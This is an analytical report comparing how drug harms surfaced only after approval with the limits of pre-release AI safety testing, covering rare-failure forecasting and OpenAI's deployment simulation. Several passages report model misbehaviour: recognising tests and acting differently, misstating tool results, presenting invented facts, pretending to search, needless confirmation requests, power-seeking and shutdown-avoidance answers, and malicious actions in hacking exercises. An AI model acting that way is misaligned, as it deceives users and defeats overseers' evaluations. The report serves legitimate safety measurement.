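The label changes relied on doctors to do the tests. Wolfe found that at one teaching hospital, only 1 of 26 longer-term patients had received all the follow-up tests the label recommended. Even full compliance might not have helped much, because a monthly test could easily miss damage that develops quickly. In *Troglitazone-induced liver failure* (2003), Graham, Green and colleagues at the FDA studied the cases reported to the agency and concluded that irreversible damage probably developed within a month in most patients.

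In March 1999, the FDA's advisers still wanted to keep the drug on the market for patients whose diabetes other drugs did not control. In June, an FDA official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the benefit still outweighed the risk for certain patients, but that the agency would reconsider if a newly launched drug of the same class proved safer. The drug left the market on 21 March 2000, three years after launch. The FDA (2000) explained that rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, which had been on sale for up to nine months, appeared to offer the same benefits with less danger to the liver.

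By that time about 1.92 million Americans had taken troglitazone, according to Faich and Moseley's *Troglitazone (Rezulin) and hepatic injury* (2001). They counted 83 reports of liver failure, or one per 23,000 patients. Graham and colleagues allowed for unreported cases and estimated the risk at one per 600 to 1,500 patients over 26 months of use. The average patient took the drug for only about ten months, which explains part of the difference. The allowance for unreported cases probably explains most of the rest.

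Faich and Moseley also found that the reported rate of liver failure fell by two-thirds between the first and third years of sales, and suggested that monitoring and better patient selection may explain the drop. Graham and colleagues' finding about how quickly the damage developed makes it hard to believe that monitoring helped. Doctors may simply have reported fewer cases once the side effect was well known.

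Troglitazone's known harm turned out to be worse than expected. The comparison had also changed by the time the FDA acted, because patients could take two newer drugs instead. Without those drugs, troglitazone might have stayed on sale with stronger warnings, as tolcapone did in the United States.

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs, in May 1999. The Los Angeles Times (2004) described a November 1996 memo in which Merck scientists expected more heart problems on rofecoxib than on aspirin in a comparison trial. That alone could mean only that aspirin protects the heart. But David Graham, the FDA scientist who had studied troglitazone, told a Senate committee that a Merck study before approval had found nearly seven times the heart attack risk at a low dose. Such a ratio can come from a handful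 of heart attacks. The original label did not mention the risk.

The first clear signal of heart risk came from VIGOR, a trial designed to compare how much two painkillers damaged the stomach and gut. Merck gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either 50 mg of rofecoxib a day or an older drug, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved the serious cases of stomach and gut damage. People taking rofecoxib also had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen.

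VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Merck preferred the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

Senator Grassley (2004), who chaired the committee's hearing, said that Merck finished VIGOR in March 2000 and gave the FDA the results in June. FDA advisers discussed them in February 2001, and the label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the agency received the data. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, complained that the new text was not in the "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He said that by 2002 one large study of ordinary patients had found twice the usual heart attack risk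 at the high dose, and another had found that naproxen made no difference to heart attacks.

A second trial, APPROVe, settled the question. It tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, this time comparing the drug with a placebo. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that rofecoxib doubled the risk of a heart attack at 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004, more than five years after launch and more than four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

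More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* applies the excess seen in APPROVe, 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, to all of them and estimates a potential 1.3 million extra events. That is surely too high, because it assumes the same added risk for someone who took the drug for two weeks as for a trial patient who took it for much longer. Graham estimated that 88,000 to 139,000 people were harmed in the United States alone, a figure that a senior FDA official disputed at the same hearing, as PBS reported.

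Doctors' reports played little part in this. In the World Health Organization's global database, the first report of a heart attack attributed to rofecoxib dates from late 2003. The statistical signal did not cross the usual threshold until the last quarter of 2004, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. Doctors look for a cause when a 45-year-old has liver failure, so a few dozen cases were enough to raise the alarm about troglitazone, but a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis rarely seems to need an explanation.

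Later evidence of harm led to rofecoxib's withdrawal. Here too, though, people had suspected the harm before approval but lacked a trial that could measure it. The same is true of other drugs of the period. Willman reports that FDA specialists had raised concerns about the heart risks of the blood-pressure drug Posicor and the liver risks of the painkiller Duract before the agency approved both in 1997. Both drugs left the market within about a year.

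### Did the FDA approve some drugs too quickly?

The FDA approved troglitazone two days before the six-month deadline for priority reviews. The 1992 law that introduced fees for drug companies required the agency to decide on 90% of applications on time or lose money. Most other drugs had a 12-month deadline, which Congress cut to 10 months in 1997.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study of drug approvals near those deadlines. CTV News reported that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the last two months before a deadline as at other times. Troglitazone and rofecoxib were both approved in that window. Of all the drugs approved in it, 14% later had a severe safety problem (a boxed warning or a withdrawal), compared with 3% of other drugs.

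The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Its own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among the deadline approvals, but not enough to rule out chance. A deputy director of its drug centre also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline anyway, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter then conceded that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, or roughly 13 drugs against 11. With so few events, four or five omissions matter a good deal, and the ratio between the two groups' rates fell from nearly five to three.

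Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They suggested that reviewers under pressure skimp on the last stage, when they settle the label and the plans for managing risk. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this paper also contained errors and did not account for obvious differences between the drugs. With clean data, they wrote, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter and his colleagues were defending their own finding.

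Downing and colleagues' later result for near-deadline approvals agrees with Carpenter's, so the association is probably real, but haste is only one explanation. Reviewers approve the easy cases early, while a drug with worrying liver results and an unhappy medical officer takes all the available time. Such a drug would be riskier than average however long the FDA spent on it.

The same difficulty affects comparisons of expedited and standard approvals. The largest is the 382-drug study of label changes by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017), summarised in Brennan (2017), *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds*. The researchers tried to pair each expedited drug with a standard one from the same therapeutic class, approved within three years of it, and found matches for 96 of the 135 expedited drugs. The expedited drugs had 38% more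 changes, with a confidence interval from 25% to 52%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Pairing by class still leaves differences in how sick the patients were and how closely doctors watched them. Public Citizen's *FDA Lax in Evaluating Drugs Approved Through Expedited Pathways, Studies Show* treats the extra label changes as a sign of weak evidence at approval. FDA staff members Moureaud, Kidd and Jones were more cautious in *Expedited approval programs and potential impact on drug postmarketing safety-related actions*, which reviews five studies, including the one that paired drugs by class. All five linked expedited approval to more frequent, earlier or more serious safety actions, though one also found that biologics with priority review had fewer serious warnings and withdrawals than other biologics. The reviewers judged the evidence inadequate to prove a causal link.

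Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* reports an analysis in which drugs tested on fewer patients generally did not have more safety problems after approval. They should have had more if limited evidence were the main cause. But the result is hard to interpret, because small trials are often for rare diseases, and few patients take the drug once it is approved, so problems have fewer chances to appear.

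### More warnings can mean better detection

The number of warnings depends on how many people take a drug as well as on how hard the regulator looks. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found that drugs with many early prescriptions were more likely to receive a boxed warning. They also found no significant difference in boxed-warning rates between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law, whereas Frank and colleagues did find one in a cohort that ran a few years later. (Nardinelli was a co-author here too.)

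The blogger Cremieux argues that the record should reassure people. When millions take a drug, a severe harm that affects a large share of them produces too many cases to go unnoticed for long. Regulators may even overreact. Cremieux's example is phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant that left the American market over a stroke risk of about one in 107,000 among women who used it. Some of that risk may have come from caffeine in diet pills that contained the drug.

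This argument is convincing for drugs that seriously injure most of their users, but it fails for rofecoxib. The drug's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients is neither mild nor rare, yet it took more than five years and two large trials to establish. One of Cremieux's readers also objected that some harms build up with use. For example, a thousand people who each smoke for a year will develop less disease than fifty who each smoke for twenty.

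Bennett and colleagues studied twenty of the worst drug and device reactions on record and found a median of 7.5 years between FDA approval and the first published report. They chose products with very large sales and many injured patients, so slow discoveries may be over-represented. Nine of the twenty reactions were discovered in phase III trials, much as rofecoxib's was in VIGOR, rather than by doctors noticing something odd.

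When Lasser and colleagues published their 20% estimate in 2002, Robert Temple and Martin Himmel of the FDA responded in an accompanying editorial, which *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002) quotes at length. They argued that trials in a few thousand patients cannot reveal every side effect, so frequent label changes are inevitable. In their view, what matters is how often a new finding changes a drug's role in practice, and the study itself showed this to be uncommon. They wrote that "it is incorrect to describe the introduction of unsafe drugs as frequent". They also criticised the use of an annual reference book to date label changes, which can happen at any time of year.

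The distinction is sound, although Temple and Himmel were defending their employer. They predicted that some common causes of serious toxicity would become rarer because companies now checked new drugs for effects on heart rhythm, interactions with other medicines and early signs of liver damage. Safety withdrawals have since become rarer among drugs approved since 2001, but boxed warnings have not. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the FDA became better at keeping out the worst drugs and quicker to warn about the others, but a greater willingness to warn instead of withdrawing drugs would produce much the same pattern.

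### When the FDA takes a warning back

The drug industry's trade association made a different complaint about Lasser and colleagues' study. It said that a count of warnings leaves out the benefits that also emerge after approval, such as the additional ones researchers found for cholesterol-lowering drugs.

Such counts can also include warnings that turn out to be too strong. Rosiglitazone was one of the two drugs whose apparent safety had helped to end troglitazone's sales, but it later came under suspicion because of heart risks. The FDA restricted its use in 2010 and lifted the restriction in 2013, according to *Thiazolidin-2,4-Dione Scaffold*. A study that ended in 2012 would have counted its approval as a failure. The FDA also added a boxed warning about amputations to canagliflozin's label and later removed it.

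Reversals like these are rare. Of the 67 boxed-warning changes that Mostaghim and colleagues examined, only three described a lower risk.

A much larger reversal came in November 2025, when the FDA announced that it would remove boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone therapy for the menopause. The warnings stemmed from a trial reported in 2002, in which the women's average age was 63. Most women who consider the treatment are at least ten years younger, and the balance of benefit and risk looks better for them. The FDA kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body.

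## How large must a test be to reveal a rare harm?

If Graham and colleagues' estimate of troglitazone's risk is right, there could have been a few cases of liver failure, or none, among the 2,510 people who took the drug in its American trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it. Each patient then has a 1 − p chance of escaping harm. If patients' outcomes are independent, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)ⁿ.

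A company that has seen no cases wants to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n people suffers the harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 100 people the limit is about 3% (the exact formula gives 2.95%). The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero.

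For troglitazone, the limit would have been 3/2,510, or about one in 840. If the true rate was one in 1,500, the trials had a 19% chance of producing no liver failures. If it was one in 2,500, as Wolfe calculated from the enzyme results, the chance was 37%. These percentages assume that trial patients took the drug for as long as later patients did. If they took it for less time, the trials were even more likely to produce no liver failures.

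The formula also gives the chance that a trial of a given size will reveal a harm. Phase III trials rarely have more than 3,000 patients. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, the chance that none of the 3,000 is harmed is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or 0.74. That leaves about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 30,000 patients.

One case is often not enough to reveal a harm, because many harms also happen to people who never took the drug. Suppose 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial and the drug doubles that to 2%. Researchers need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, by the standard sample-size formula. If the drug instead doubles a risk of 0.1%, they need about 23,500 per group. This helps explain why it took two large trials to establish rofecoxib's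 effect on the heart, even though the effect was far more common than one in 10,000.

### How many people take a drug before approval

The main international standard is E1, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common testing rules. It covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), which reproduces the guideline, about 1,500 people should take such a drug before approval. Between 300 and 600 of them should take it for six months, and 100 for at least a year.

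If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction within the year, the guideline applies the rule of three and treats this as reasonable assurance that the true rate is no higher than 3%. Companies are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. They may need more patients if animal studies or similar drugs have raised a particular concern, if the drug's benefit is small, or if the drug might cause more cases of an illness that is already common.

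*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for orphan medicines and 9,772 for vaccines. These counts include healthy volunteers and anyone who took even one dose, so they overstate how many people used a medicine as patients later would.

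The median programme across all new medicines has also shrunk, from about 1,900 people in 2011 to mostly below 900 since 2017, partly because more of the new medicines treat rare diseases or narrow groups of patients. Bouwman and colleagues also report that 46% of ordinary medicines for long-term use fell short of the E1 recommendations, up from 20% in the previous decade. That comparison is weakened by gaps in the public reports, which did not give the six-month figure in a usable form for 57 of the 71 medicines behind the 46%; only 14 clearly had too few patients.

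A trial's length can matter more than the number of patients in it. The European Union approved ingenol mebutate, a gel for sun-damaged skin, in 2012, after 1,165 people had used it in trials, none for more than three days. Later evidence linked the gel to a higher rate of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020. Testing ten times as many patients would not have revealed this risk if they had also used the gel for three days with no longer follow-up.

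In the United States, researchers have mostly measured the size and length of pivotal trials, the ones on which the FDA bases an approval. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) found that the median pivotal trial for drugs approved from 2015 to 2017 had 467 patients, about 279 of whom received the new drug, and lasted 24 weeks. Twenty years earlier, the median trial had 277 patients and lasted 11 weeks.

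But the FDA now relies on fewer pivotal trials. The share of approved uses with at least two fell from 81% to 53% over the same two decades. By 2024, 69.4% of new drugs had won approval on a single trial, according to Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. Accelerated approvals are based on even fewer patients. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* gives a median of 164 patients and ten months for those granted between 2009 and 2018, most of them for cancers and blood diseases.

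The table applies the two calculations to these sizes.

| Test | People given the product | Highest rate a clean result leaves open | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median US pivotal trial, 2015–2017 | 279 | 1 in 93 | 3% |
| Median EU programme, orphan medicines | 333 | 1 in 110 | 3% |
| ICH E1 recommendation | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 14% |
| Median EU programme, ordinary medicines | 1,787 | 1 in 600 | 16% |
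| Upper end of phase III | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| Median EU programme, vaccines | 9,772 | 1 in 3,300 | 62% |

Companies choose trial sizes mainly to find out whether a drug works. A few hundred people are enough to reveal a benefit to one patient in five, but not a harm to one in 5,000.

### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind of use it will later get, and sees no failures. That is about as many prompts as a typical vaccine trial has participants, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about the same, at 3 per 10,000 prompts. At a billion queries a day, a model failing at that rate would fail 300,000 times daily, though the test result is also consistent with no failures at all.

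A billion queries a day is a realistic scale for a deployed model. Jones, Tong and colleagues write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Use has grown since then, and OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

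About 1.92 million Americans took troglitazone over three years, or 765 for each person who took it in the American trials. Rofecoxib had 80 million users, or about 45,000 for each person in a median-sized European trial programme for an ordinary medicine.

If an AI model is tested on 10,000 prompts and then receives a billion queries a day, the ratio of queries to test prompts is 100,000 to one after the first day. After three months, about the time between Claude Fable 5 and its successor, it is 9 million to one. Companies divide their traffic among several models, so the ratio for any one model would be lower, but even a tenth of that figure is far above anything in the drug record.

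Much larger tests are possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Even if a developer tested a single model on that many, at a billion queries a day the ratio of use to testing would reach about 770 after one day, roughly the same as troglitazone's after three years. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of responses, or 30,000 per billion.

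How much the ratio matters depends on the harm. A patient deciding whether to take a pill cares about the risk per patient, which is the same whether a thousand people take it or a million. The same goes for someone who might get a wrong answer from a chatbot. But if a single failure could be disastrous, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, the relevant measure is the total number of failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a billion queries, a developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

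### Forecasting failures that never appeared in the test

Researchers can learn about a rare harm without seeing it by measuring how close the test came to producing it. Wolfe did this for troglitazone by extrapolating from the patients with very high enzyme levels.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a comparable method for language models. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query its *elicitation probability*. A test that samples each query once records only whether that one answer was harmful. The elicitation probability also distinguishes queries that came close to producing a harmful answer from those that had almost no chance of producing one.

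The method then goes as follows:

1. The tester takes a sample of queries, say 1,000, and measures the elicitation probability of each, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. The tester ranks the queries and looks only at the top of the list. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst queries. The value that only one query in 100 exceeds indicates roughly what to expect from the worst of 100 queries, and the value that only one in 1,000 exceeds does the same for 1,000.
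3. The tester converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. In symbols, log(1/n) = a × score + b, where n is the number of queries and a and b are constants.
4. The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries expected after release.

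Suppose, for illustration, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). Testing ten times as many queries reduced the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore about 1 in 50, far higher than the probability for any query in the test.

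The same line gives the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send n queries once each. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is one query's elicitation probability. It can be high even when every query looks safe. For example, if users send a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

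### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

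Over a wider range of tests, which used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk across 10,000 to 90,000, the share of forecasts within a factor of ten fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were much closer than that, so a minority must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, which is probably the more important difference for a safety test.

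Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a key ingredient. The forecasts performed well there, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

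They also tested the method on misaligned behaviour by giving a model thousands of different job descriptions and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again better than those based on the bell curve, but a model's quiz answers may be weak evidence of what it does when it has real tools.

The forecasts were less impressive in a more practical experiment, where the researchers used them to decide whether an attacker with a fixed budget should write queries with a cheap model or an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

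None of the tests extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, about twice the largest extrapolation they tested, and the line is fitted to ten points.

The most important assumption is that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from the same pool, and they did not study what happens when the assumption fails. A developer can get closer to meeting it by testing on past conversations or running a small trial release. But the way people use a model changes even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people take on a broader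 range of tasks the longer they use ChatGPT, and that its users are becoming more diverse. Attackers also change their queries on purpose once they see what the model refuses.

### Newer ways to measure rare failures

In Jones and colleagues' method, measuring small elicitation probabilities takes the most compute. If a model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to measure the rate for that query alone.

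Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, an old technique for studying rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it readily gives harmful answers, and sample from this altered model. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose that 200 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that the altered model was 4,000 times more likely than the original to produce each of those 200. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is then 200/500 × 1/4,000, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly.

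The researchers also sampled repeatedly from five small open models, giving them 313 harmful requests with no attempt at a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

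Small changes in wording also greatly changed the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording. The lower figure is uncertain because the 10,000 samples they used as a check were too few to confirm anything so rare. At a 28% chance, asking a dozen times would very likely produce at least one harmful answer.

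Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only the model's answers. Suppose one random prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer. The tester makes small changes to those prompts, keeps only the variants that still produce unusually long answers, and finds that one in ten of these produces an extremely long one. If a third stage finds that one in ten of those answers is longer still, the estimated probability of an answer that long is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000, even though no stage had to measure anything rarer than one in ten.

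Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce runaway answers that waste computing power. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts are strings of words that a formula generates from random numbers, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method is a fair way to compare models, but it has yet to be tried on anything dangerous.

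*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the idea by changing the model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate. A model could become more predictable by failing more often, so the training uses only adjustments that also lower the risk score on a task.

### Where AI testing has the advantage

Drug companies could not do most of this. A tester can put the same question to the same model as often as the budget allows, but a company cannot return a patient to the first day of treatment and start again. A company also cannot make a more fragile copy of a patient to see what goes wrong first.

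AI testers can also search deliberately for the prompts most likely to make a model fail, and they routinely do. Drug researchers could not ethically seek out the people most likely to die from a drug and give it to them, and trials often exclude frail people instead. A deliberate search can uncover in an afternoon a failure that random testing would need millions of prompts to find.

A search for failures cannot show how often they will occur in use. Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare ever to come up in use, and may miss common ones because the searchers looked in the wrong place. A developer who finds a jailbreak after a week of trying still doesn't know how many users will run into it.

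The cause of a bad result is also easier to identify in an AI evaluation than in a drug trial. Nobody can tell whether a drug caused a single heart attack among 3,000 trial patients, but evaluators know that a model's instructions for a poison came from the model. This advantage shrinks when they need to know whether the model's answer led to harm in the world.

### Where drug trials have the advantage

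A drug harm that affects one patient in 10,000 generally continues to affect about one in 10,000 as sales grow, because patients don't look for ways to make a drug hurt them, even if some misuse it. The rule of three depends on that stability. With a model, someone who finds a prompt that causes a failure can use it a thousand times in a morning and post it online. A failure that occurs in one random query in a billion may then become common within a day, and no test on random queries would have revealed the danger.

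Trial participants also resemble later patients more closely than test prompts resemble real use, though the match is far from perfect. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* describes trial populations as small and selected, and the women in the 2002 hormone therapy trial were much older than most women who consider the treatment. But a 63-year-old and a 50-year-old have the same organs and break down most drugs in much the same way.

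Test prompts can differ from real ones in almost any respect. Williams and colleagues write that developers tend to use handcrafted or artificial scenarios, or real prompts chosen because they are likely to cause trouble, and that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The resulting failure rate may be too high because the prompts are unusually hard, or too low because they leave out prompts that users will later come up with. For example, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the off-limits target in OpenAI's set of hacking exercises, but sometimes took malicious actions in the UK AI Security Institute's set. The rule of three would have put a limit on the failure rate in the first set but not in the second.

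### Why a million queries are not a million patients

The rule of three requires n independent trials. If a developer draws a million queries at random from future use, the trials are independent and the limit of 3 in a million is valid for that model in that use. Most large test sets are not drawn this way. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and has a computer produce 100 variations of each by changing names and details. If the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the 10,000 prompts amount to only 100 independent trials. A test with no failures then puts the failure rate below 3%, rather than below the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

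The effective sample size usually lies between these two extremes. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r. In this case, m is the number of prompts in each group, and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 variations and an r of 0.1, the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 920 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 0.3%. The developer can't measure r from a test with no failures.

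Repeating a prompt has the same drawback. Angell and colleagues collected more than 3 million answers from each model, but to only 313 requests. They learned a great deal about those requests, but their rewording experiment showed that the results don't necessarily hold when the wording changes slightly.

AI failures can also be more concentrated in time than drug injuries. Three thousand patients all have different livers, and a drug that damages a few of them does so at scattered times over months. A million queries, however, go to copies of one model with the same flaws. If a popular new task or a widely shared prompt exposes one of those flaws, the model fails for everyone who tries it. A model that averages 300,000 failures a day might have hardly any for weeks and then several million in an afternoon.

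The number of queries hardly matters for a base rate across releases. That rate measures how often models turn out to be less safe than their developers concluded, so each model counts once, however many people use it. Troglitazone likewise counts as only one of the 748 drugs in Frank and colleagues' study.

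## How well have pre-release tests predicted the behaviour of released AI models?

Counting the models that turned out less safe than their developers concluded requires comparing predictions from pre-release tests with the models' behaviour after release. Developers rarely publish predictions precise enough for this. An exception is the deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave and then measured how often it did.

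### How OpenAI made its forecasts

The method replaces invented test questions with real ones. What people ask the current model is a good guide to what they will ask the next one, so the researchers have the new model answer messages that users sent to the old one. There are five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
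2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in place of the one the user received.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

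OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as a complement to the company's existing safety tests.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All are from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence on the model. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

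The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results. They reconstructed their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after both models were in use.

### How close the forecasts came

The 60 forecasts covered 20 categories for each of three new releases. Most were within a factor of two to five of the rate the researchers later measured. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

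That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will score well. The published GPT-5.4 figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, compared with 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

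| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
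| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the harmful-content categories. In 13 cases, the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the standard test in 7 (54%), about what chance would give.

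Three of the standard test's six errors were in one category, support for extremism. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test could not distinguish between models in this category. In real use, the failure rate rose, fell, and then rose more than fivefold, but it stayed below the upper limit implied by zero failures in the test.

The simulation's one error among the larger changes was on sexual content, where it predicted a fall between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but the measured rate rose by two-thirds. When the researchers also counted the smaller changes, the simulation's lead narrowed, with 20 of 27 predictions correct against 16 for the other method.

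### Where the forecasts failed

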